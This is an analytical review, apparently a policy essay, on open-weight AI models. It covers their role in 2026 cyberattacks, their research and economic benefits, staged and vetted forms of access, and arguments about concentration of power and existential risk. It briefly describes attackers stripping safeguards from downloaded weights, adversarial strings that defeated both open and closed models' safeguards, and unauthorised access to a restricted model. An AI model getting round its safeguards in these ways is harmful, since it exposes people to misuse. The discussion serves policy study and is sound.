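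The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects attackers to benefit more than defenders, at least in the short term. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, has argued that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency's view contradicts the other assumption behind the low finding, that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, accepts that attackers will have strong open models. Unlike Anthropic, he would put less effort into keeping frontier models from attackers and more into getting defenders to adopt AI quickly, even if some attackers gain access to closed models as a result.

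On 1 December 2026, the NCSC announced what it called a significant step up in cyber capability, after two AI models solved the hardest range that AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that nobody had planted a flaw in that range for the models to find. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, one could solve the same range between April and July 2027. AISI has warned that earlier lags don't predict whether open models will repeat a sudden jump, but GLM-5.3 came close to matching Mythos Preview at building exploits less than five months after it.

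### Attacks in 2026 and the part of open models

Reports of real attacks came later than the test results and were scarce for some time. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took this as an argument against banning open models. However, a month is a short time, and victims seldom learn which model an attacker used.

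The NCSC's statements changed during November. On the 3rd, its officials said that AI was helping companies find and repair far more flaws, and that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had repaired over a thousand flaws in a month. Three weeks after its officials' statement, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

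The attackers were using agentic frameworks, programs that let a model carry out a series of steps by itself. Security professionals had built the frameworks to test their clients' defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC attributed the low cost of such attacks largely to the wide availability of the frameworks and to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

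The NCSC's phrase is the most direct official link between open weights and actual cyberattacks, but it also names another source: resellers who give criminals unlawful access to closed models. Some of the attacks would therefore have happened even if no developer had ever published weights, but how many is unknown because the NCSC gave no breakdown by model. It said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no ability that a typical attacker lacked, though they worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently. It added that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that the frameworks are still noisy enough to detect easily.

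The low finding of February 2024 no longer describes what open models can do. It also rested partly on the absence of known attackers who automate their work with such models, and some are now known. No one has measured how much harm openness itself has added. To do so, investigators would have to establish which model was used in each attack and whether the attacker could have switched to a resold closed model at a similar price.

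The companies involved are unlikely to give a neutral answer. A Lawfare article cites an Axios source close to the Trump administration as saying that leading AI companies or their allies lobby it every three to five months to ban open-weight models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned in August about open models with cyber skills near the frontier, three days after Axios reported Z.ai's scores. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, another DeepLearning.AI letter, accuses the closed developers of using safety to hold back cheaper competitors. Those competitors and the companies that host their models have an equally large stake in avoiding a restriction.

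## What open weights were said to contribute to research and innovation

Kapoor and colleagues trace the benefits of open models to the same properties that make misuse hard to control. A developer who can't see what an attacker does with a model can't see a hospital's patient records either, and if nobody can withdraw a copy from a criminal, nobody can withdraw it from a researcher. The papers claim five main benefits for science and business:

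| Benefit | Property behind it | Who claims it | Evidence in the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applications | Anyone can modify the model | Seger, Kapoor, Eiras and their colleagues | Examples, such as models adapted to one language |
| Privacy | The model can run on the user's own machines | Kapoor and colleagues, Eiras and colleagues | Argument, without measurements |
| Reproducible science | A downloaded copy stays as it is | Kapoor and colleagues, Eiras and colleagues | Closed developers regularly retire models |
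| Outside scrutiny | Anyone can examine the model | Seger, Kapoor, Eiras and their colleagues | Problems that outsiders found in earlier technology; studies of open models |
| Lower cost | The weights are free, and rival companies can host them | Eiras and colleagues | A press comparison of costs for large and small organisations |

### New applications and privacy

A company that builds a product on a foundation model often wants to adapt the model to a trade, a language or its own documents. With the weights, it can fine-tune the model however it likes or shrink it to run on cheaper hardware. Eiras and colleagues point to the many adapted models on Hugging Face, such as Latxa for Basque and LeoLM for German. They also consider it risky to build a product on someone else's API, because the provider can change or remove the model without warning.

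These examples show that people adapt open models, but not how much worse they would have done with closed ones. Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to be harder to improve over time. A closed developer can learn from its users' conversations and feedback, which open developers generally don't see. Because users adapt open models in so many ways, nobody gets the savings from serving one model to everyone. Researchers were looking for ways to merge separately tuned models, which might recover some of this loss.

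The privacy benefit depends on where the model runs. Some closed providers let customers opt out of data collection, but Kapoor and colleagues note that it isn't always clear how these providers store, share and use data. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to rely on a provider's promises, which matters most in fields such as healthcare and finance. If it rents an open model from a hosting company, its data goes to that company. Few organisations own enough hardware for a model as large as Kimi K3, so the benefit is greatest for smaller models. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that even then, some businesses will have to pay for extra data protection.

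### Science and outside scrutiny

Other scientists can't repeat an experiment if the model used in it has changed or disappeared. Kapoor and colleagues report that closed developers have undermined reproducibility by regularly retiring models. Safety measures can also hinder legitimate research. To simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, one team used models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed such output.

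Kapoor and colleagues caution that weights without training data support only some kinds of research. Researchers have to compare a model with its training data to find out whether it picked up a bias from the data or made the bias worse. They also need the data to check that it didn't contain the test questions. Few open developers publish their data, so the caveat applies to most of the models that Kapoor and colleagues call open.

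Journalists and auditors can test a model more thoroughly if they have its weights, and people from groups that a technology harms have often noticed problems its makers missed. But outsiders can't learn from the weights about the workers who labelled the data, the energy used in training or what happens once people start using the model. Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2023 index, which several of them helped compile, in which major open developers were generally more transparent than closed ones. But a company willing to publish weights may simply be more willing to publish everything else, so the index doesn't show that publishing weights makes a developer transparent.

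In the short paper, Eiras and colleagues make the stronger claim that open source improves public trust. Their evidence is a survey in which 61 per cent of people were ambivalent about AI or unwilling to trust it. That result doesn't show that openness would increase trust. The respondents' main worries were cybersecurity, harmful use and job losses, and open weights could make at least the first two worse. Eiras and colleagues themselves doubt that transparency is enough, since most people can't understand technical research.

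The case for open weights is stronger for research. APIs often hide the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, which researchers need for many kinds of analysis. Eiras and colleagues cite direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method of training a model to follow human preferences with less computation, as an example of what openness makes possible. It's a good example because researchers need to change a model's weights to test a new training method.

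### Integration, safety and capability

Openness can speed up some kinds of progress more than others. Seger and colleagues distinguish integration progress (finding new uses for existing models), safety progress (making models more reliable and easier to understand) and capability progress (building more powerful models).

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" argues that open weights help most with integrating models into products. More people can experiment, and a company with the weights and full documentation can tune a model for its product and test the two together as often as it likes. The paper's example is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap fine-tuning method that it credits to open-source communities that had to save money and computing. Microsoft researchers introduced LoRA, though open-source developers did much to spread it.

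Open weights help some safety research, because outside researchers often can't get enough access to the best models and some of their work needs the weights. But many couldn't afford to run the largest models even if they had them. Seger and colleagues add that in 2023 the methods for studying a model's internal workings were too immature for the largest models, so publishing those models would not yet have helped such research much.

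Seger and colleagues say that openness contributes less to capability than to integration. They never explicitly rank capability against safety, but their reasons suggest they would put capability last. Training a leading model takes money, data and specialists that few organisations have, and they cite a forecast that the computing alone would soon cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Open-source developers can still contribute ideas and train new specialists, but large companies can adopt those ideas and have the computers to exploit them. Seger and colleagues would count faster capability progress as a benefit only if it brought more good than additional risk.

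Their ranking depends partly on how they sort the examples. They count fine-tuning as integration, even when it greatly improves a model, because the improved model still relies on abilities that somebody else paid to create. If they had counted it as capability, openness would have looked more useful for advancing capability.

Open models have since come within months of the frontier, but this does not necessarily refute the judgement on capability. Companies with large budgets built the leading ones, and they mostly followed the closed developers. Some may have trained their models on closed models' answers, a practice known as distillation. Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that, if they did, open models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". The newsletter Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* adds that distillation is getting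 harder, because what matters now is the training environments that closed developers keep private.

### How far open-source software is a guide

In their short paper, Eiras and colleagues base their economic case largely on the success of open-source software. The best-known example is Linux, which volunteers and companies have improved together for decades. Seger and colleagues agree that this collaboration made Linux quick to develop, cheap to maintain and able to compete with Windows.

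Open-weight models don't improve the way open-source software does. A programmer who finds a faulty line in Linux can correct it and send the correction back, which improves the program for everyone. Nobody can read a model's weights like that, and people who fine-tune a model usually end up with their own separate version while the original stays the same. Open-weight models therefore lack much of what made Linux cheap and good, at least until merging these versions works well.

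Most open-source programs cost little to run once installed, whereas a large model needs expensive processors for every answer. Eiras and colleagues conceded that an organisation also has to pay for staff and management, and that whether it saves money depends on its size and experience. In the long paper, they expected open models to become cheaper than closed ones in the mid term, as specialised companies competed to host them. This part of the analogy has held up well. By September 2025, as many as 19 companies offered the same open model on one platform, and models with more hosts tended to be cheaper.

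Somebody also has to pay for the training, and volunteers can't share that cost the way they share the work on Linux. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) used Hugging Face data to study why developers publish their models, and estimated that the short-term benefits covered less than half of what openness cost the developer at the time. Developers must therefore have expected a later return, and could stop publishing if those expectations changed. A low price for users may also hide costs that other people bear. Chinese developers can draw on state investment funds and subsidised computing, although *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) warns against treating any particular model's price as simply a subsidy.

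### What scientists use

Kapoor and colleagues asked competition regulators to measure the economic benefits of open weights, but warned that these benefits might not appear if customers chose models mainly for their quality. Academics have made most of the measurements since then.

*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 500,000 papers that cite foundation models. It used a language model to sort the citing sentences, separating papers that only mention a foundation model from those that use or customise one. By 2024, 1.5 per cent of scientific publications used or customised a foundation model. Since 2019, 78 per cent of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. Scientists customised open models in 40 per cent of cases and closed models in 18 per cent.

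The difference in customisation is some of the best evidence that scientists use what is distinctive about open weights. It isn't proof, because scientists who plan to customise a model will choose one that lets them. The 78 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because scientists had far more open models to choose from. Of the foundation models in the study's database, 48 per cent were open and only 9 per cent were closed models that outsiders could use.

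Nearly three-quarters of the models adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, while the largest Llama 2 had 70 billion. In every field, the average model was at least three years old when the paper came out. The most common kind of model analysed images. Seger and colleagues never proposed restricting models like these, so the study provides little evidence about what science would lose if developers held back the most capable ones.

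Scientists' use of closed models started from a low level but grew by 423 per cent a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24 per cent for open models. Much of the growth came from language models with more than 100 billion parameters. Trišović and colleagues worry about what this means for openness in science. The growth also suggests that many scientists accept a closed model when they want a very capable one.

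### What users save

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much money open models save. They studied OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models and handles about 1 per cent of the market. In the summer of 2025, a million tokens cost $0.23 on average with an open model, almost 90 per cent less than the $1.86 charged for a closed one. Open models scored about 90 per cent as high as closed ones on leading tests, but closed models still handled about 80 per cent of the tokens. Nagle also works with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

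Nagle and Yue then identified, for each week, the closed models that an open model beat on both test score and price. They calculated that if everyone using those closed models had switched, customers across the market would have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025. This figure, which appears in their summary, is hypothetical and assumes that customers care only about price and test scores. Customers may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as the cost of switching or distrust of Chinese models, which made up much of the better and cheaper alternatives.

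A less prominent calculation in the same study comes much closer to measuring the added benefit of open models. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models had not existed, the people who used them would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more, or 1.0 to 3.5 per cent of the market, for the cheapest closed models that were at least as good. The saving was small because relatively few people used open models and because some closed models, such as the smallest versions of Google's Gemini, were cheap too.

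The calculation leaves out models that people run on their own machines or have fine-tuned, and the value of research that builds on open models. It also assumes that closed developers would have charged the same prices without open competitors. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, reporting that closed developers cut their prices measurably after each major open release. If the releases caused the cuts, people who never use an open model benefit too. The timing alone doesn't prove that they did, since the price of using language models was falling anyway.

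The estimate is also out of date. Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models handled 69.1 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter by mid-2026, so the same calculation would probably now give a much larger saving. But Tunguz cautions that OpenRouter is not the whole AI economy, and the change may be slower elsewhere, since OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and compare prices daily. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* records that some American firms have moved work to Chinese open models to save money, but also that the use of closed models kept growing.

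All these comparisons depend on test scores. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a report by Mozilla in which open models trail closed ones by as little as 3 per cent on some measures. Both organisations campaign for openness. Interconnects points out that public tests seem to miss many of the most impressive improvements in closed models. If so, some of the cheaper open models in these studies were not as good as the closed models whose scores they matched.

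### What openness adds to a good closed service

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing risk but applied no similar procedure to the benefits. They attached caveats to each benefit but still called the benefits significant. Several of them had been less cautious two months earlier in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), where they presented the benefits for competition, innovation and transparency as established and called the marginal risk "the critical question".

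Eiras and colleagues wrote in their long paper that they considered both the marginal advantages and the marginal drawbacks of open models. They compared open models with closed ones throughout, but mostly by argument and example. Their short paper more usefully suggested that developers compare each open model with its closest commercial rival. Seger and colleagues went furthest in questioning the benefits, asking how much openness would add to each one if developers tried to achieve the same thing by other means. They were much less strict about risks, as Kapoor and colleagues complained. Their comparison of openness with the alternatives was also partly hypothetical, because some of those alternatives, such as special APIs for researchers, barely existed in 2023.

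A fair comparison would set open weights against a good closed service that exists or could easily exist, such as one that lets customers fine-tune its model, keeps old versions available and promises not to store their data. For most new applications, open weights would then add little except a lower price. They would add more for a hospital that may not send records to anyone, or for a scientist who needs to examine the model's internal activity or repeat an experiment in ten years. A downloaded copy stays with its owner, whereas the provider of a closed service could break its promises, change its terms or go out of business.

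Like the risks, the benefits of a release depend on which open models people already have. A biologist who uses a small image model from 2021 gains nothing when a company publishes the weights of a much larger language model. A software firm that wants cheap help with programming may gain a lot, but only as far as the new model is better or cheaper than the last open one. The saving that Nagle and Yue calculated is what customers would have lost in 2025 if every open model had vanished, and none of these papers proposed removing them all. Withholding a single highly capable model would cost customers less, because they could keep using the older ones.

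## Staged release and other restricted forms of access

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can still let outsiders use, test and study the model. Seger and colleagues describe several ways to do this and ask developers to consider them before publishing the weights of a highly capable model. Most of these methods keep the model on the developer's computers, so the developer can change or withdraw access. The exception is the gated download, which gives outsiders a copy of the weights.

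### Ways to share a model without publishing it

In a gated download, the developer sends the weights and training code to selected people, who run the model on their own hardware. Under a "know-your-customer" rule, the developer would have to vet these people first and record what they plan to do, what they have done before and who funds them. The developer can also put a unique fingerprint in each copy, which might show whose copy leaked but wouldn't undo the leak.

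A research API lets approved researchers do things with a hosted model that ordinary customers can't, such as fine-tune it in unusual ways or compare several versions of it. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) worked out what such a service should offer. Bucknall also co-wrote the Seger paper, which recommends research APIs.

Outside auditors test a model before its release or check the developer's own tests. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, red-teamed GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. Auditors can do a lot of red-teaming just by sending prompts and reading the answers, but they need a research API or a gated download to find out what a model could do after fine-tuning.

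A safety bounty rewards unvetted members of the public for reporting failures. In an early trial with ChatGPT, OpenAI received more than 1,500 submissions for prizes worth $20,000 in total. The submissions revealed few problems that its own red team had missed, but OpenAI learned which kinds of attack people tried most.

Outside developers can also write plugins, which connect a hosted model to other services. The model's developer or a third party would review each plugin before publication.

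| Form of access | Who decides | What outsiders can do | What they lose compared with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Developer | Use each version as it appears | Time |
| Gated download | Developer, after vetting | Run, examine and change the model | Permission to share it |
| Research API | Developer or an independent board | Whatever their permissions allow | Freedom to change plans without asking |
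| Audit or red-teaming | Developer, unless the law requires an audit | Look for dangers, often before release | Control over the depth and length of their access |
| Safety bounty | Developer sets the rules; anyone can enter | Report failures they find as users | A view inside the model |
| Reviewed plugin | Developer or outside reviewer | Connect the model to other services | The ability to change the model |

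The Seger paper also proposes democratic oversight of release decisions, which is less a form of access than a way to spread control.

### GPT-2 in four stages

Seger and colleagues recommend a staged release, in which a developer offers larger and larger versions of a model through an API. At each stage, the developer monitors how people use the model, fixes what problems it can and decides whether to continue. If it has to add many safeguards, that counts against publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards.

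When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, it published the weights at every stage, so it could postpone the next version but couldn't withdraw versions it had already released. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions, and OpenAI reported the scores with the final release.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 | What OpenAI published with the model |
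|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 | Sample text from all four versions, to help people detect it |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 | A first report and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Cornell was one of four universities and institutes that studied the unreleased versions. OpenAI gave these partners the model under a non-commercial contract, access through a secure interface, or both, so the staged release also included a form of gated access. Solaiman and colleagues report that the contracts took extensive negotiation, that no standard agreement would have suited everyone, and that each additional partner made a leak more likely.

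In August, OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers found selected GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. It said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it still published the 774-million-parameter version. In November, OpenAI gave as a reason for publishing the largest version that its credibility score was only 0.19 points higher than that of the 774-million-parameter version. This was an early use of marginal risk with a moving baseline, since the comparison was with the most recent release. The increase over the version released in May was 0.84 points.

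OpenAI's detection program recognised text from the largest version with about 95 per cent accuracy, but the company had estimated in August that a detector in actual use would probably need at least 99.9 per cent. On a website with 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them machine-written, a detector that misclassified 5 per cent of each kind would catch 950 machine-written posts but also wrongly flag 4,950 human ones.

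To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It divided possible attackers into people with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. It found idle talk and a few explicit plans for misuse, but no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. Each version produced propaganda for its ideology.

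The monitoring was reasonable evidence that unskilled attackers who talked in public were not an immediate threat. It showed little about governments, though OpenAI knew that several had experimented with GPT-2. It also could not show how people would misuse the largest version, which OpenAI had not yet released to the public, or whether the delay had prevented any misuse. Attackers may have held back because GPT-2 was hard to control. They may also have lost interest when the press did, which is how OpenAI explained the decline in discussion.

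Other developers' work also limited what the delay could achieve. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. By November, language models larger than GPT-2 were public. OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give future developers a complete example of a staged release. The GPT-2 case shows how to stage a release better than it shows that doing so prevents harm.

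### What researchers need

Bucknall and Trager reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out how much access researchers need. The table combines their findings with the Seger paper's.

| Type of research | Access it needs | Did ordinary APIs provide it in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking: measuring what a model can do | Large numbers of automated prompts; sometimes fine-tuning | Mostly |
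| Alignment: making a model follow people's wishes | Flexible fine-tuning, related models of several sizes, details of the training | Partly |
| Interpretability: explaining how a model reaches its answers | The ability to read and change its weights and internal activity | No |
| Reproducibility: checking an earlier result | The same version of the model, clearly labelled and still available | Not reliably |

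Five of the 15 papers on evaluation relied entirely on an API, but none of the 44 on alignment or interpretability did. The researchers behind those 44 mostly used open models or models their own organisations had built. Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said access strongly influenced which projects they took on. The sample of papers is small, and it favours company insiders because Bucknall and Trager began with papers from AI companies and research groups and then added papers that cited them. It is therefore a poor guide to how common each kind of access is, but these limits don't change what access each kind of research requires.

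Researchers also need information about the model. One researcher published an explanation of a model's behaviour that assumed its developer had trained it on human feedback, then learned that the developer had not. A research API would have prevented this mistake only if the developer had also disclosed how it trained the model.

Seger and colleagues doubted that interpretability researchers would yet gain much from the largest models. They relied on one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees, who said the methods weren't "computationally doable" on models that large. The interviewees did agree that the field was at an early stage, and most of its work used small models, some with only one layer. But Bucknall and Trager expected that access to a model's internals could become essential if the methods matured.

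In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that the methods also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model far larger than the one-layer models of earlier work, though not Anthropic's largest. Anthropic's researchers found millions of features, which are patterns of internal activity that often match recognisable concepts. They could do this because Anthropic had the weights. Outsiders need the developer's permission to study a closed model in the same way, and the argument that they would gain little from access is much weaker than it was in 2023.

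*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still found ordinary APIs too shallow and inflexible for many important kinds of research and evaluation.

### Objections and the answers to them

Gated downloads can leak, as LLaMA did. Seger and colleagues would therefore vet recipients carefully and send weights only to people whose work requires them. People who don't need the weights would use an API, which offers better protection. An API can also be breached, though a developer that discovers the breach can close it. Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview since its release that April.

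When developers retire hosted models, they hinder other research as well as replication. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) points out that researchers often want to study old models after new ones appear. Bucknall and Trager want research APIs to keep old versions available, and Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends stable, clearly labelled versions. This would solve the problem for as long as the developer kept its promise to maintain the old versions.

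A developer that chooses its own auditors may prefer ones who are less likely to report embarrassing failures. Seger and colleagues suggest that governments make audits mandatory for large and potentially dangerous models. They would also have auditors publish their reports or send them to a government overseer, and require developers to say what they did about the findings. These rules would make bad results harder to hide, but they would not guarantee a good audit, because the field was too new in 2023 for anyone to judge auditors' skill easily.

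Even honest researchers can lose some independence when a developer controls what they may study. If the developer lets them study a model's bias but not its ability to deceive, their work on bias may be excellent, but the developer has still chosen the subject. Seger and colleagues call this problem "independence by permissions." Researchers may also find it hard to tell which permissions matter, since they don't know everything the developer suspects about its model and the developer has little reason to tell them.

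They propose a body with members from several sectors to decide who gets access and how much, and thought the UK's new Frontier AI Taskforce might take on the role. Mozilla also wants policymakers to set up an independently mediated programme, and GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* suggests that a neutral third party could decide which uses to permit. Bucknall and Trager warn that such an organisation could breach competition law or give leading companies even more power. It would also have to choose fairly among applicants. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the concern that access programmes could entrench existing inequalities between researchers.

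Seger and colleagues concede that restricted release also delays the benefits. A cautious developer may lose customers to a faster one. Regulation could prevent this by making every company wait, but the people who could have used the model in the meantime would still go without it. For them, the delay is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm, and the GPT-2 release shows how difficult that is to establish.

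### Releases to vetted users in 2026

In 2026, leading developers began to restrict their models' most dangerous abilities to approved users. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

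Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best cyber tools, so the programme reached only a tiny fraction of its intended users. The company said it could not yet release the model generally because nobody had built good enough safeguards. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 came close in less than three, so the chosen defenders had only a short head start.

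The US government then began to decide who could use some models. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but took them offline within days after the government barred foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June the government let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI announced that only government-approved customers could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI accepted this as a temporary step but said it should not become "the long-term default".

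Security experts objected to the restrictions on Fable, which Anthropic had presented as a safer version of Mythos. Alex Stamos of Stanford, who is also an executive at an AI security company, had read an analysis of the model by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to a closed model. Seger and colleagues had hoped that a public body could prevent developers from favouring their friends, but the Fable case shows that officials can also restrict access on disputed grounds.

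Developers later settled on offering one version of a model to everyone and a less restricted one to approved users. In September, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that OpenAI planned a broad release but would let only a limited group of testers use the model's full power. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and the public Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos.

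This arrangement gives ordinary users a very capable model without waiting for anyone to solve the problem of misuse. But it works only while the safeguards hold and the weights stay private.

Vetted access has also opened to more users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access in October, so that security teams could apply for the one that suited their work. Anthropic's public models still block most cyber work, including some that is harmless. Eligible customers on any paid plan can take part, according to the company's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*. For biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes similar access to a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for vetted developers and US government partners.

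Approved users give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety, though it exempts some customers who already had an agreement that it would not store their data.

These programmes mainly offer a model that refuses fewer requests. This helps people who defend networks or design proteins, but it does little for interpretability researchers or anyone trying to repeat an old experiment.

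*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside testers still typically receive too little access, information and time. These shortages can make each other worse, since a tester who knows little about a model needs longer to find its weaknesses. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are now expected to give evaluators adequate resources, which should make it harder for them to offer a token test.

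More access also creates more opportunities for theft and tampering. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends matching security measures to the risk of each kind of access and limiting how long access lasts. These measures could make developers more willing to let outsiders in. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap in access between insiders and outsiders may widen, and urges safety researchers to make equal access a priority. It considers AI's value as labour as well as a subject of study, since a company whose staff have a much stronger model can do far more research than the outsiders who are supposed to check its work.

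## Whether open release spreads control over AI

Under every form of restricted access, a developer or a government decides who may use a model and for what. People who think AI companies have too much power may object to this even when the decisions are sensible. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI when it published Stable Diffusion, said the company trusted the community rather than "a centralized, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But Stability AI was also unelected, and it made an irreversible decision for everyone else when it published the model.

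### Who sets the rules for a model

The first benefit Kapoor and colleagues list is that open models spread the power to define acceptable behaviour. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will and won't do. Kapoor and colleagues compare this power to that of social media platforms, since people increasingly find information and communicate through foundation models. Anyone who builds on an open model can change the behaviour its developer chose. A charity that teaches sex education, for example, could retrain a model that refuses to discuss the subject.

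Open release spreads control over AI because people outside the original developer can fine-tune the model. But that control goes to people who build products. People who use a charity's chatbot built on an open model, for example, have no more say over its answers than they would have over ChatGPT's. Attackers can use the same control to remove safeguards.

Kapoor and colleagues also worry about monoculture, the dependence of many products on one model. They compare it to the widespread use of Intel and ARM-based processors, which allowed the Meltdown and Spectre attacks to endanger a huge number of computers at once. Products built on the same model might likewise all fail in the same cases, or make what people write more uniform. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that open models may reduce the problem because people customise them more.

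Open release may reduce the risk of an AI monoculture, but this is uncertain. The strings of characters that defeated two open models' safeguards also worked on closed models. If separately trained models share a weakness, different versions of one model probably share it too. A free model can also become popular enough to create a monoculture. In their long paper, Eiras and colleagues list cultural homogenisation among the long-term risks shared by open and closed AI.

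The effect of open release on competition depends on the market. Open weights let more companies compete to build products without first training a model. But training a rival model is still expensive. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training the Llama 2 series at about $6 million, and a leading model cost more. They concede that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing.

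### Meta's reasons for giving models away

In his open letter of July 2024, published with the release of Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg made the argument about dependence on behalf of a very large company. Meta reaches many of its users through Apple's phones, and he complained that Apple's fees and rules had limited what Meta could build. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed AI model in the same way. He argued that if Meta published Llama and other companies built tools around it, Meta would always have a good model that no rival could take away. He added that Meta could afford this because it didn't make money by selling access to models.

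Zuckerberg's letter also argued on safety grounds that if everyone had models of a similar generation, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep smaller bad actors in check. This may be a reasonable hope, but it relies on power remaining unequal, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's claim that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few companies.

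### The claim that openness lowers existential risk

Eiras and colleagues go further in their long paper, arguing that openness makes human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe less likely. They think existential risk has received too much attention, but they still consider how openness would affect it if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. Their argument depends on what they call technical alignment, meaning that an AI system behaves as its creators and providers intend, though it may still be bad for everyone else.

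Eiras and colleagues believe that if AGI arrived before anyone had achieved technical alignment, nobody could control it and so nobody could contain it. By then it would hardly matter whether the weights were public. They argue that openness would help earlier, because many more scientists could work on alignment. Academics would also discover failures sooner, and their warnings might delay the dangerous system. The public could use open systems to watch for misuse of closed ones.

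Eiras and colleagues argue that if technical alignment succeeds, the danger comes from whoever controls the system. A company might use it for profit at humanity's expense, and they cite the past conduct of tobacco and oil companies. They find it "inconceivable" that today's balance of power could survive if only one company or government had an aligned AGI. If everyone had one, they argue, regulators could keep companies in check and consumers could protect themselves. They also hope open AGI would help societies settle conflicts and cooperate on problems such as climate change.

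The claim about research has some support, since people who study alignment and interpretability often need a model's weights. But they may not need the weights to be public, because a research API or a gated download could serve many of them. Eiras and colleagues also contrast companies, which have an incentive to keep improving capabilities, with academics, who have focused on evaluating safety. Yet Anthropic's own staff showed that interpretability methods worked on a large commercial model. And if outsiders discover that a model is dangerous only after its developer has published the weights, the developer can use their warning when building the next model but can't recall the published one.

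### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

People often say that open release democratises AI. Seger and colleagues reply that "democratising AI" has at least four meanings, and that open release helps with some much more than others.

| What is to be democratised | Meaning | What open release adds | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
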